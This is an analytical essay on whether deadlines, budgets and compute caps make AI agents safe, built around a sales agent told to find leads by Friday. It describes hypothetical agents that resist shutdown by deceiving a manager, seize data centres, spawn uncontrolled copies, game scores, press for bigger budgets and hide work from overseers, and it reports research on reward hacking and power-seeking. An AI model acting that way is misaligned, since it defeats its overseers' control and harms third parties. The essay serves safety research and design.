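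Liebman and Mahoney used the government's ratings of 686 large computing projects, worth $130 billion, to test whether the late money was well spent. The ratings ran from 0 to 10 and combined cost, punctuality and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer.

| Share rated below 4 out of 10 | Last week of the year | Rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
| By money spent | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| By number of projects | 10.6% | 5.7% |

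The gap is much wider when measured by money than by number of projects, so a few very large failures account for much of it. Depending on the controls used, projects from the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), the published version puts the increase at 2.3 times or more.

The difference came almost entirely from the officers' judgement rather than the figures for cost and punctuality, which agencies can improve by resetting their milestones. Officers too new to have seen the projects start gave late ones similarly low marks, which suggests that the low marks didn't just reflect memories of a rushed start. Late projects also did worse than others from the same purchasing office, so the result isn't only due to bad offices leaving things until September. The evidence is less clear on whether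 the late projects were poor ideas that agencies had kept in reserve or decent ideas that staff handled in a hurry. Competitive contracts in the last week more often attracted only one bidder, which suggests that haste played some part.

Since 1992 the Department of Justice has been able to carry over some unspent money for computing projects. It spent only 3.4% of its computing money in the last week of the year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. Its other money did expire, and spending from it surged about as much as at other agencies (9.3% against 8.5%). This is good evidence that expiry causes the surge. There is almost no evidence here on the quality of year-end projects, because the department had only one computing project from the last week of a year, which happened to be its best.

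Letting an agency carry over unspent money works only if the agency trusts Congress not to take the money back. If Congress cut the next budget by every dollar saved, the agency would do better to spend the money. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, full and reliable carry-over would let Congress cut budgets by 13% with no loss of value. A two-month grace period would bring two thirds of that gain.

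If the sales agent's job and budget both end on Friday, letting it carry money over gives it no reason to save, so the company has to give unspent dollars a value in some other way.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return agreed to decide on most applications within a fixed time. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals were concentrated in the last two months before these deadlines. The odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those months as for drugs approved at other times.

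Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The FDA disputed the finding, and its staff reported no statistically significant difference in the agency's own records. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Even if difficult drugs take longer to review, that alone would not explain a cluster of problems just before the deadline, since drugs approved after it took longer still. It is well established that approvals bunch before the deadline, and plausible that this causes harm, though the size of the harm is uncertain.

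The deadline required a decision, not an approval, so a reviewer with doubts could meet it by rejecting the application or asking for more data. If rushed approvals did cause harm, they did so even though staff could have met the deadline honestly. The sales agent can also finish on time honestly, because it can always hand over a short list.

### When somebody always pays

The budgets discussed so far were enforced, but some are not. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai described state-owned firms in socialist economies that lost money year after year but hardly ever closed, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or higher official prices. He called this a soft budget constraint. The firm has a budget on paper, but its managers expect a rescue if they exceed it, so they put less effort into cutting costs and more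 into winning over the officials who hand out the money.

The same shift appears in the sales agent example. With $400 and its usual return of 10√*B*, the agent gets 200 leads. If it spends a spare hour improving its ads by 5%, it gets 10 more. If it instead spends the hour writing a case for another $200 and the manager agrees, it gets about 45 more. Asking is therefore the better use of the hour whenever the chance of a yes is above about 22%. If the manager agrees nine times out of ten, asking brings in about 40 extra leads on average, four times as many as improving the ads.

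It is hard to enforce a limit once it has been reached. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explained why even a sensible funder gives in. Suppose an agent orders a custom customer list that costs $700 and will be worth $500. Nobody would approve that at the start. But once the agent has paid $400 and run out of money, the manager can spend $300 more and receive something worth $500, so the manager pays. An agent that foresees this can start projects that would never have been approved as a whole. If it knew the manager would refuse, it would have no reason to start them.

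A manager who routinely raises an agent's cap from $400 to $600 loses more than the extra $200. The agent may plan for $600 from the beginning if its notes from earlier weeks show that the manager always raises the cap. It also gains by choosing work that is worthless when half done, because the manager then has to pay for the rest when the software pauses the agent at the cap. Making the first cap smaller doesn't help, because the agent asks for more money sooner. A refusal the agent can predict would help, even though refusing will sometimes mean abandoning a job that another $50 would have finished.

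### Where the comparison fails

Larkin's salespeople gave away their employer's money to increase their own pay. An AI agent earns no commission, and its behaviour comes from its training and instructions. Many agents left alone with a large budget stop early, which few people on a 25% commission would do. Kwak adds that such pay schemes attract people who care mostly about pay, so the results may not apply even to other kinds of staff.

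Some of the poor contracts of late September probably came from tired officials with too many files, and some of the dip in January from people resting. A model doesn't tire in that way, although it may lose track of rules over a long task. It can also do in an afternoon what would take a sales team months, so a bad incentive that costs a software company 7% of its revenue when its salespeople respond to it might cost more when an agent does.

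A salesperson who will still be there next quarter has a reason to hold deals back, but also a reason not to cheat a customer they will meet again. An agent that finishes its work on Friday and keeps no memory has neither reason. Yet models sometimes react as though they had a job to lose. In the experiment with joke images, agents made more harmful choices under a rule that removed them for missing a target, even though they lost no income by being removed.

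Liebman and Mahoney's result is least affected by these differences, because it does not depend on selfishness or tiredness. It requires only that the spender wants results, doesn't know what the rest of the period will bring and puts no value on leftover money. An agent told to get "as many leads as possible by Friday, with $400" fits that description if it takes the instruction literally, but not if it reads the $400 as a sign of how much the company would like to spend.

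The reward a model receives in training is the closest thing it has to a commission. If developers score practice jobs by the number of leads on the list when time runs out, training will strengthen whatever raises that number, including listing unchecked addresses and making promises that fall due later. The habit could then appear in jobs with no deadline, much as the model trained under a 4,000-token cap kept stopping early after the cap was removed. The sales studies may therefore be more useful for deciding how to score agents in training than for predicting the effect of a single "by Friday" in a prompt.

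## Would a deadline or compute cap make a very capable maximizer safe?

If an AI agent planned better and worked much faster than any person, and took the goal "as many leads as possible by Friday" literally, it could do far more damage before the deadline than any sales team. Today's agents are not strict maximizers, so the evidence about such an agent comes from arguments, some mathematics and experiments on simpler systems. "Safe" here means that the agent doesn't seize resources, resist being switched off or cause lasting harm to get more leads.

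### Jobs that end

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the most developed case for limits. Drexler argues that superhuman abilities need not take the form of one agent with its own plans, and could instead come as services that each do a particular job and then stop. A translation system, for example, may need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but its job ends with the translated text, so acquiring money or computers for later would not help it do that job.

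This is a reply to an older argument, known as instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess, and which therefore has a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. But such projects take time to become useful, and Drexler replies that in a job with a narrow scope and a near end, they waste effort that the agent could spend on the job itself. High intelligence doesn't change this, because an agent can apply any amount of intelligence to a small, short task.

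Limited resources are also supposed to help. Competing services have to finish quickly and cheaply, so developers will remove anything that doesn't contribute to the task. Drexler writes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can also charge a system more for computation than it costs them, to make it less likely to work out elaborate plans.

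Drexler expects stronger optimization to reduce side effects if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and if the score also deducts for resource use and unintended effects on people. The leads request has a time limit but few other limits. The leads can come from anywhere, the agent can spend all $400 without lowering its score, and the score deducts nothing for annoying strangers. A Friday deadline therefore gives the company only part of the protection Drexler describes.

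Drexler does not claim that a world of AI services would be safe. People could use the services to build dangerous agents, and the system as a whole would still tend to accumulate resources, much as an economy does. One of his examples is a learning system with internet access whose objective is to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. A Friday deadline wouldn't rule out that plan, which might take only an afternoon.

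### The danger in long plans

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, connect the danger to long-term planning. If developers give an advanced system the objective of maximizing its reward and later withhold reward, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop. They want governments to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They doubt that testing could show such agents are safe to release, because tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies.

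Cohen explains the reasoning in an interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. An agent that had secured the highest possible reward would still face some chance that somebody would interrupt it. It could always make that chance a little smaller by using more energy, so it would never have a reason to stop. An agent that realizes it is being tested also has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

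If reward stops counting at a fixed time, the agent has much less future reward to protect. Cohen's proposed design, Boxed Myopic AI, relies on this. The agent works in a sealed room with a person and maximizes only the reward it receives during the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may accurately predict how its advice will affect the world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen thinks people could build such an agent, though it couldn't interact with the economy at high speed.

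The sealed room is as important to this design as the end of the episode. The sales agent's episode ends on Friday, but the agent isn't in a sealed room. From Monday morning it can write to strangers, open accounts and spend money, and the results come back in time to affect its reward. Its short horizon only removes the reward for plans that take longer than a week.

### When does it pay to prepare?

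We can calculate how much protection that gives. Suppose the agent finds *r* leads a day and has *T* days left. It could first spend *c* days on preparation that doubles its rate, such as getting control of more computers.

1. If it starts work at once, it finds *rT* leads.
2. If it prepares first, it finds 2*r*(*T* − *c*).
3. Preparing gives more leads only if 2*r*(*T* − *c*) > *rT*, which simplifies to *T* > 2*c*.

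Suppose a maximizer has a five-day deadline and can double its speed by preparing first. Two days of preparation would be worthwhile, because it could then do six days' work in the remaining three. If preparation took three days, it could do only four days' work in the time left, so it would skip the preparation. By Wednesday evening, with two days left, it would skip any preparation that took more than a day.

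More generally, if preparation multiplies the rate by *m*, it pays when *T* > *cm*/(*m* − 1).

| Effect of preparation | Pays if the time left exceeds | Longest preparation worth doing with five days left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 11*c* | 11 hours |
| Twice as fast | 2*c* | 2.5 days |
| 10 times as fast | 1.11*c* | 4.5 days |
| 100 times as fast | 1.01*c* | Almost 5 days |

A deadline discourages an agent from preparing at length for a modest gain, but does little to stop it preparing for an enormous one. If taking over another company's data centre would make the agent a hundred times as productive, a maximizer given a week would spend nearly all of it on the takeover, provided it could finish shortly before the deadline.

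The agent may also be able to prepare more than once. If every *c* days of preparation doubles its rate again, it should keep preparing until only 2*c* days remain. With 10*c* days available, it would spend 80% of its time preparing and still finish with about fifty times as many leads as if it had started work immediately. Real gains would run out sooner because the number of possible customers is limited. Still, a deadline that is slightly too long could turn an agent that gathers no resources into one that does little else until near the end.

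Whether a deadline is too long depends on the agent's speed. An agent that works ten times as fast can finish the three-day project in 7.2 hours, so preparing is worthwhile whenever more than 14.4 hours remain. To restore the original protection, the company would have to cut its deadline from five days to half a day. Some delays don't shrink, such as waiting for a supplier to approve an account. If one of the three days is spent waiting, the fast agent needs 1.2 days in all, and preparing is worthwhile when more than 2.4 days remain, which is still well within the week.

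A fixed deadline therefore protects least against the most capable agents, the same agents for which Marklund and colleagues found flawed objectives most dangerous. Differences in agents' speed also make it hard to write a law against long-term planning. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, the host reads out a definition of a long-term planning agent that refers to "a long time horizon" without giving a length. A week may be short for an agent that works at human speed but long for one that can do a year's work in that time.

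### Less search, less exploitation

A compute cap can also protect people by limiting how many plans the agent compares, which makes the agent less likely to find a strange plan that scores very well.

In best-of-*n* sampling, a simple form of search, a language model writes *n* answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this moves the output from the model's usual behaviour. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each answer, then average over the answers that selection produces. The result is in nats if they use natural logarithms.

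1. Rank all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on it.
2. The highest of *n* draws then has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ at position *u*. Good answers have become up to *n* times as likely, and bad ones much less likely.
3. Averaging log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers gives log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This comes to about 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,024, so 64 times as much computing adds only about 4 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper limit, though many papers treated it as exact. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many draws the program compares.

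Drawing fewer plans lowers the chance of picking a disastrous one. Suppose that one in a million of the model's plans is disastrous, and that the scoring program always gives such a plan the highest score. The chance of picking a disastrous plan is then at most 16 in a million with 16 draws, and about one in a thousand with 1,024 draws.

These limits apply to a single choice. If the agent makes 1,000 choices in a week, each from 16 new draws, the risk may reach 1.6%. The limits also help only if harmful plans are rare. For a sales agent, a plan to email 100,000 strangers is more common than one in a million and would probably appear among the first 16 draws.

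### How much optimization is too much?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when selection goes further. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large scoring model took the place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then optimized answers for the imitation's score. The large model's score, standing in for real quality, rose at first and later fell. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gain followed

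*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the imitation. They had seen results for up to 1,000 draws when they chose this formula, and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If quality peaked at 16 draws, it would return to its starting level at about 4,200. A cap on the number of draws could therefore prevent most of the harm if we knew roughly where the peak was. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

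*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious early-stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

Later work showed that the pattern can vary. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, under fairly general conditions that best-of-*n* sampling meets. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a moderate cap could stop the process at its worst point. Their method for finding the best setting needs some examples whose true quality is known. A company could get these by checking a sample of its leads, but the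 checks would cover only harms it knows to look for.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far optimization can usefully go with a given amount of information about people's preferences. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons between answers that taught the scoring model what people prefer, and *K* is the divergence allowed. Once *K* is well above log *M*, further optimization mostly exploits the scoring model's errors. The law fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and scoring models of three sizes.

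Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log *M*, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. To let an agent optimize much harder without exploiting errors, its owner would have to provide vastly more information about what they want, and the sales company has provided only one sentence.

The right cap also depends on how easily the model can find a flaw in its score. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that almost never cheated at the start learned to exploit a flawed score within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them cheated in over 96% of the final tests. Their honest performance got worse as the cheating spread, so a developer who waited for the usual signs that training had finished would have stopped too late.

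Limits on divergence and compute are harder to use for safety when an agent is very capable. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small divergence budget. A good planner also needs less compute to find an unusual plan. If a plan consists of ten choices between two options, checking every combination takes 1,024 evaluations, but a planner that can judge each choice separately needs only 20. A compute cap that keeps a crude search close to ordinary plans may therefore still let a better planner find unusual ones.

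### What the goal leaves out

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, an enchanted broomstick scored on whether a cauldron is full at 1 p.m. still floods the workshop, because each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. Arbital notes that the broomstick could also destroy the world after 1 p.m. without lowering its score. It could cause harm after the deadline even if that harm isn't part of its goal. For example, if turning off the taps would take a few seconds that could go into one more bucket, a maximizer leaves them running, because its score doesn't depend on what happens after 1 p.m.

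The sales agent could similarly write a program that emails strangers and recruits other people's computers to send more. Making the program shut itself down on Friday evening would take an extra hour. The agent would lose a few leads in that hour and gain none from the shutdown, so it would release the version that keeps running. So some of the worst results of a short job can come from careless haste, even if the agent has no plans for the following week.

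In the Disney cartoon behind the example, the broomstick repairs itself and makes helpers when its master tries to destroy it. A time limit on the first broomstick doesn't automatically apply to the helpers. Arbital raises the same concern about an AI's internal components. If one component tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, for example, the AI contains an open-ended maximizer even though its main task has an end.

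### Being stopped before the deadline

An agent that cares only about leads found by Friday has no reason to resist being switched off after Friday, which is an advantage over an agent whose goal has no end. But it still has a reason to resist being switched off before then.

Suppose the agent finds 20 leads a day and learns on Wednesday evening that the manager is about to stop it. It would lose the 40 leads it expects to find by its deadline on Friday evening. If it can give up one lead to spend an hour misleading the manager, with a one in ten chance of success, it saves 4 leads on average. By late Friday afternoon, it would have so few leads left to find that the same deception wouldn't be worth the effort.

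*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version of this. It proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, the best policy for most possible goals is to keep the agent's options open. The theorems mainly concern agents without a fixed end date, but the counting argument behind them also applies to tasks with a final step.

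Suppose the agent chooses among three actions every hour, and each sequence of actions leads to a different final result. With two hours left, it can reach nine results if it stays on and only one if somebody switches it off. If its goal scores these ten results at random, being switched off scores highest one time in ten. With one hour left, it scores highest one time in four. When no time is left, the agent has no choices to protect. A deadline therefore weakens the motive to resist, but in this example most goals would still give the agent a reason to resist an hour before the end.

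Real goals are not random, and a developer may train an agent to accept being switched off, so the count doesn't predict how often a trained model would resist. It does show that a deadline alone is a poor substitute for that training, because a manager who notices something wrong will usually want to stop the agent before the deadline.

### A year's work before tomorrow

These calculations assume one agent working at a steady rate, but a deadline doesn't limit how many agents work at once. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did about 20,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent more than two years.

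Starting copies is also an unusually quick way to prepare. If an agent takes ten minutes to start 949 copies, and the work divides evenly among them, it will get more done by starting them than by working alone if it has even slightly more than ten minutes left. Almost any useful deadline is longer than that, so to prevent this a company would have to control who can start an agent and on whose account.

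Not all work divides so well. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, copies working in parallel can finish it at most ten times as fast as one agent. Copies can easily split up a search of directories for leads, but not a negotiation with one large customer. Many dangerous projects probably include steps that have to wait for other people or for earlier steps, so 950 agents with a day each are not equivalent to one agent with two and a half years, though they can still do far more than one agent could in a day.

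A cap on total computing limits parallel work if every copy draws on the same budget. A thousand agents can use up that budget in an hour, or one agent in several weeks, but the amount of computation is the same. A shared compute cap is therefore a better safeguard than a deadline for a company that worries about copies.

A fixed amount of computation will achieve more over time, however. With the stopping controller that Ehab and colleagues built, for instance, the same budget would yield about two and a half times as many answers on one set of mathematics problems, with no loss of accuracy. If the computation needed for a job halved every year, an unchanged cap would allow eight times as much work after three years. A company that set the cap by testing one model would need to test again with each new model, and lower the cap if it wanted to keep the agent's abilities the same.

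### The deadline in the prompt and the goal in the model

A deadline such as "by Friday" may be part of what an agent wants, or only the time when somebody will stop it. If the agent cares only about leads found by Friday, it has nothing to gain from the following week. If it wants as many leads as possible and a timer will stop it on Friday, it would gain from starting a copy that the timer doesn't control.

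The wording of the request doesn't determine which of these a model has, because training shaped its goals, insofar as it has any, before it read the request. A model that has learned to do what its instructions ask will probably treat Friday as the end of the task, while one that has learned to care about the company's growth may treat it as a day when somebody checks the numbers. Both would work hard all week, so the company couldn't easily tell them apart by their lead counts. It would have to look for work that is useful only after Friday, such as hidden notes or programs left running, and a capable agent might avoid leaving these where it expects somebody to look.

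Developers have more influence over this than users. Training under a token cap left one small model with a habit of stopping early that outlasted the cap, and training for short horizons might have an equally lasting effect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a method of this kind in *MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes how a model receives credit for a task with several steps:

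- Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later in the task. If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training strengthens it, even when nobody understands why it helped.
- MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval. The overseer considers whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task, but doesn't wait to see how things turn out.

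In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it received credit for tests that the overseer thought were good, but not for making the second step easier, and it didn't learn to write overly easy tests.

For the sales agent, MONA would weaken the incentive behind the preparation-time calculation. Suppose that in training, the agent can spend Monday getting control of extra computers, and that this doubles the number of leads it finds by Friday. Ordinary training rewards Monday's action based on Friday's total, while MONA rewards it only if an overseer looks at the plan on Monday and approves. The overseer can still consider long-term benefits and approve of a better search tool, so the agent isn't limited to actions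 that bring in a lead within the hour.

The method gives up some ability, because a model that can't learn from delayed results won't discover a plan that works for reasons its overseer can't recognize. Such plans are part of the appeal of very capable agents, so developers who compete on results may prefer to train on whole tasks. An overseer can also make mistakes, or start to approve plans because they sound persuasive.

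MONA doesn't prevent a model from exploiting its reward within a single step, either, so developers have to decide how much an agent may do before the next judgement. A one-minute step may be short enough if the agent can send only one email in that time, but not if it can send 100,000, because they will all have gone out before the overseer decides whether to approve the next step.

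## How else can "as many leads as possible by Friday" be limited?

Even with a deadline and a budget, the agent can find more leads by spending the same budget more efficiently, using resources that nobody counts, delaying costs until after Friday, or getting the limit raised. The company can rewrite the request to restrict each of these. In the advertising example, where *x* dollars bring in 10√*x* leads, we can calculate how a strict maximizer would respond.

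### A target or a price

| Request | Spending | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| As many leads as possible, up to $400 | $400 | 200 |
| As many leads as possible, up to $5,000 | $5,000 | 707 |
| 150 leads as cheaply as possible, up to $400 | $225 | 150 |
| Leads at $10 each minus spending, up to $400 | $400 | 200 |
| Leads at $10 each minus spending, up to $5,000 | $2,500 | 500 |

If the target is 150 leads, the agent reaches it after spending $225, since 10√225 = 150. Spending the remaining $175 would add 50 leads beyond the target, which don't count. The shadow price of the $400 cap therefore falls to zero, and the agent has no reason to ask for more money. It also has no reason to save money unless the request includes "as cheaply as possible".

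A target has the opposite effect when the cap puts it out of reach. With $200, the agent can get only 141 leads. If anything short of 150 counts as failure, the next $25 is worth more to the agent than the first $200. The economist Herbert Simon called aiming for a good-enough level "satisficing", and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that a simple satisficing learner never settles on an option when its target is too high.

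Alternatively, the company can put a price on spending. If each lead is worth $10, the agent maximizes

10 × 10√*x* − *x*.

After the agent has spent *x* dollars, another dollar brings in 50/√*x* dollars' worth of leads, which equals its cost when *x* is 2,500. The agent stops there by itself, with 500 leads worth $5,000, so a $5,000 cap makes no difference. A $400 cap does limit its spending, and because another dollar at that point would bring in $2.50 worth of leads, the agent would gain from getting the cap raised.

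The result depends heavily on the $10 value per lead. An agent that values a lead at *v* dollars spends 25*v*² dollars, so doubling the value quadruples the spending. If leads are really worth $5 each, an agent that values them at $10 spends $2,500 on leads worth $2,500, and the company gains nothing. With the right value, it would have spent $625 and earned the company a $625 profit.

The price must also apply to each additional lead rather than to the average cost per lead. If the company accepts an average cost of $10, as an advertiser can with Google's Target CPA, a maximizer spends $10,000 on 1,000 leads and again leaves no profit.

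Neither a target for leads nor a penalty on spending limits how many emails the agent sends. At 2 leads per 1,000 emails, it could reach 150 leads by emailing 75,000 strangers, without buying any ads. Each email brings in an average of 2 cents' worth of leads, so a penalty of more than 2 cents per email would stop the agent from sending them.

### Do agents respond to a price?

These calculations assume that the agent maximizes the priced score, but a company using a commercial agent can usually only put the price in the prompt. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested how well that works. Their agents could take up to eight actions to answer each question, using a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text.

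When the tool was failing, the agents rated its results useless at least 97% of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated five results in a row useless on 284 questions. Without intervention, it answered only one of those questions, but when the software made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

The researchers then told agents that each call cost 0.05 and a correct answer earned 1. Three small models still waited until their last action to answer, and did no better than when they knew only their budget. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher because it answered almost every question, but it answered whether or not its searches had been useful.

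Telling the agent in its prompt to answer after five useless results in a row also worked only partly. When the software enforced the same rule, every model succeeded more often with a failing tool, and doubling the budget didn't change when they stopped. Small models told only their budget answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth when the budget doubled, and did no better.

So the company would do better to let the scaffold apply the price, for example by stopping once the latest $50 spent on ads has brought in fewer than five leads.

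### How sure is sure enough?

An agent with a target may keep working just to be more certain of meeting it. Suppose some leads turn out to be useless, the agent can't tell which, and the number of good leads averages 10√*x* with a standard deviation of 15.

| Chance of at least 150 good leads | Average number needed | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | $225 |
| 95% | 175 | $305 |
| 99% | 185 | $342 |
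| 99.9% | 196 | $386 |

A maximizer that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure spends the whole $400, which raises its chance of success to 99.96%. It would also spend the full amount if the cap were $5,000.

The request can also set a threshold on probability as well as on amount, by asking for the cheapest plan with at least a 95% chance of 150 good leads. The agent then spends $305 under either cap. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies a formal version of this problem: finding the smallest budget that covers the cost of a random process with probability at least τ. It gives a formula for a budget that is always sufficient, which grows with −ln(1 − τ). Raising τ from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds as much to this budget as raising it from 90% to 99%, and at 100% the formula gives no finite budget.

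Reducing the uncertainty may be cheaper than buying more leads. If checking addresses cuts the standard deviation from 15 to 3, the agent needs only $240 of ads for a 95% chance. The checks are worth doing if they cost less than $65.

A probability threshold doesn't determine how the agent reaches its goal. Arbital points out that a broomstick could flood the whole workshop and still pass the 95% test. The sales agent could pass by spending $5,000 unless its instructions include the word "cheapest", and even then it could pass by emailing 100,000 strangers for free.

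*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that accepts limits on several quantities at once. The company could ask for 150 to 170 leads, at most $400 and at most 500 emails, without deciding how many emails a lead is worth. At each step, the agent chooses among actions that keep the expected totals within those limits, favoring more cautious ones. This works whenever the limits are achievable, provided the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and the agent has an accurate model of it.

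The guarantee covers only expected totals, so the company would still need an enforced cap to control what happens in any single week, just as it would with a cap on average spending.

### Emails, promises and poor leads

The company can also limit particular effects or change when and how it counts leads. The costs below use numbers from the earlier examples.

| Measure | Place it guards | Cost in results |
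|---|---|---|
| At most 5,000 emails, one per person | Uncounted resources | 190 of the 200 leads from emailing 100,000 people |
| At most 10 free consultations | Costs after Friday | 50 of the 60 leads from an unlimited offer |
| Count only leads that pass a check | Costs after Friday | The useless leads, and time for checking |
| Score the list a month later | Costs in the month after Friday | Slower and noisier feedback |
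| Keep the last two hours for handing over | Costs after Friday, and requests for more time | About 8 leads |

None of these limits stops the agent from trying to get more leads from the same budget, which the company usually wants it to do. A target number of leads or a price on the agent's time would stop it.

To prevent mass emailing, the company has to limit how many people the agent emails as well as how many emails each person gets, because an agent limited to one email per person can still write to 100,000 people. Limiting what the agent can promise means giving up some leads, but some of those would cost the company more than they're worth. For example, if a free consultation takes an hour of staff time that costs $40, and a lead is worth $10, the company loses $30 on each lead from the offer. Cutting the offer from 60 consultations to 10 saves $1,500.

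Limits like these should be enforced in software as well as stated in the prompt. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a case in which an operator told an agent not to reverse a software release on a live system. Two runs of the agent took the same early steps and diverged only after the prohibition had dropped out of one run's summarized history. A sales agent that works all week may have its history summarized many times. If the email tool blocks every message after the 5,000th, the limit holds even when the agent's history no longer includes it.

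A manager can check quality by testing a random sample of the leads. A sample of 20 will almost certainly include a useless lead if 30% of them are useless, but if only 5% are, it will miss them all more than a third of the time. A maximizer will also work towards whatever the check measures. If the check only tests whether an address accepts email, the maximizer will collect working addresses whether or not their owners want the product.

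Scoring the list a month later can improve results, because the agent no longer gains by skipping checks or by preferring a few leads before Friday to many more after it. But if 5% of leads become customers, a list of 200 yields about 10 customers, give or take 3, so the company will struggle to tell a good week from an average one. The later score also affects the agent only if the agent knows about it in advance or its developers use it in training. Problems that appear in the second month still don't count.

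Reserving time for the handover has the same purpose as a wrap-up message, but the company sets the reserve before the work begins. In those two hours, the agent can end its ads, list the promises it has made and shut down any programs it has left running. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls for software that predicts what an agent will use and intervenes before the budget runs out. Such software could reserve more time when there is more to hand over. The paper also suggests that agents may need to negotiate their budgets according to the value of the goal. Negotiation would suit an agent that reports honestly, but it would give a maximizer an official way to press for a higher limit.

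### Choosing from ordinary behaviour

To set limits on emails and promises, the company has to foresee the problem. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" is a design for limiting harms that nobody has listed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution γ over possible plans, such as the plans that human sales assistants would make, weighted by how often they would make them.
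2. Rank the plans by the number of leads they should bring in.
3. Keep the best fraction *q*, for example the top 10%.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

This makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among ordinary plans. If *c(a)* is the hidden harm from plan *a*, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ *P(a)c(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ(a)c(a)*.

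Choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee does better on the agent's own objective.

Suppose ordinary plans bring in 50 to 150 leads, spread evenly across that range. One plan in 10,000 is to email 100,000 strangers, which brings in 200 leads and does $50,000 of harm.

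| Method | Average leads | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan | 100 | $5 |
| Top 10% | 145 | $50 |
| Top 1% | 150 | $500 |
| Best plan | 200 | $50,000 |

The 10% quantilizer gets most of the benefit of choosing well. Narrowing the choice to the top 1% adds about 5 leads but multiplies the expected harm by ten.

The guarantee is only useful if ordinary behaviour is fairly harmless. *when to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people may leave some failures out of an objective, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Ordinary behaviour in sales can be harmful. Sales staff at the software company Larkin studied gave large discounts to get deals into the right quarter, so the top 10% by sales might include some of the worst discounters.

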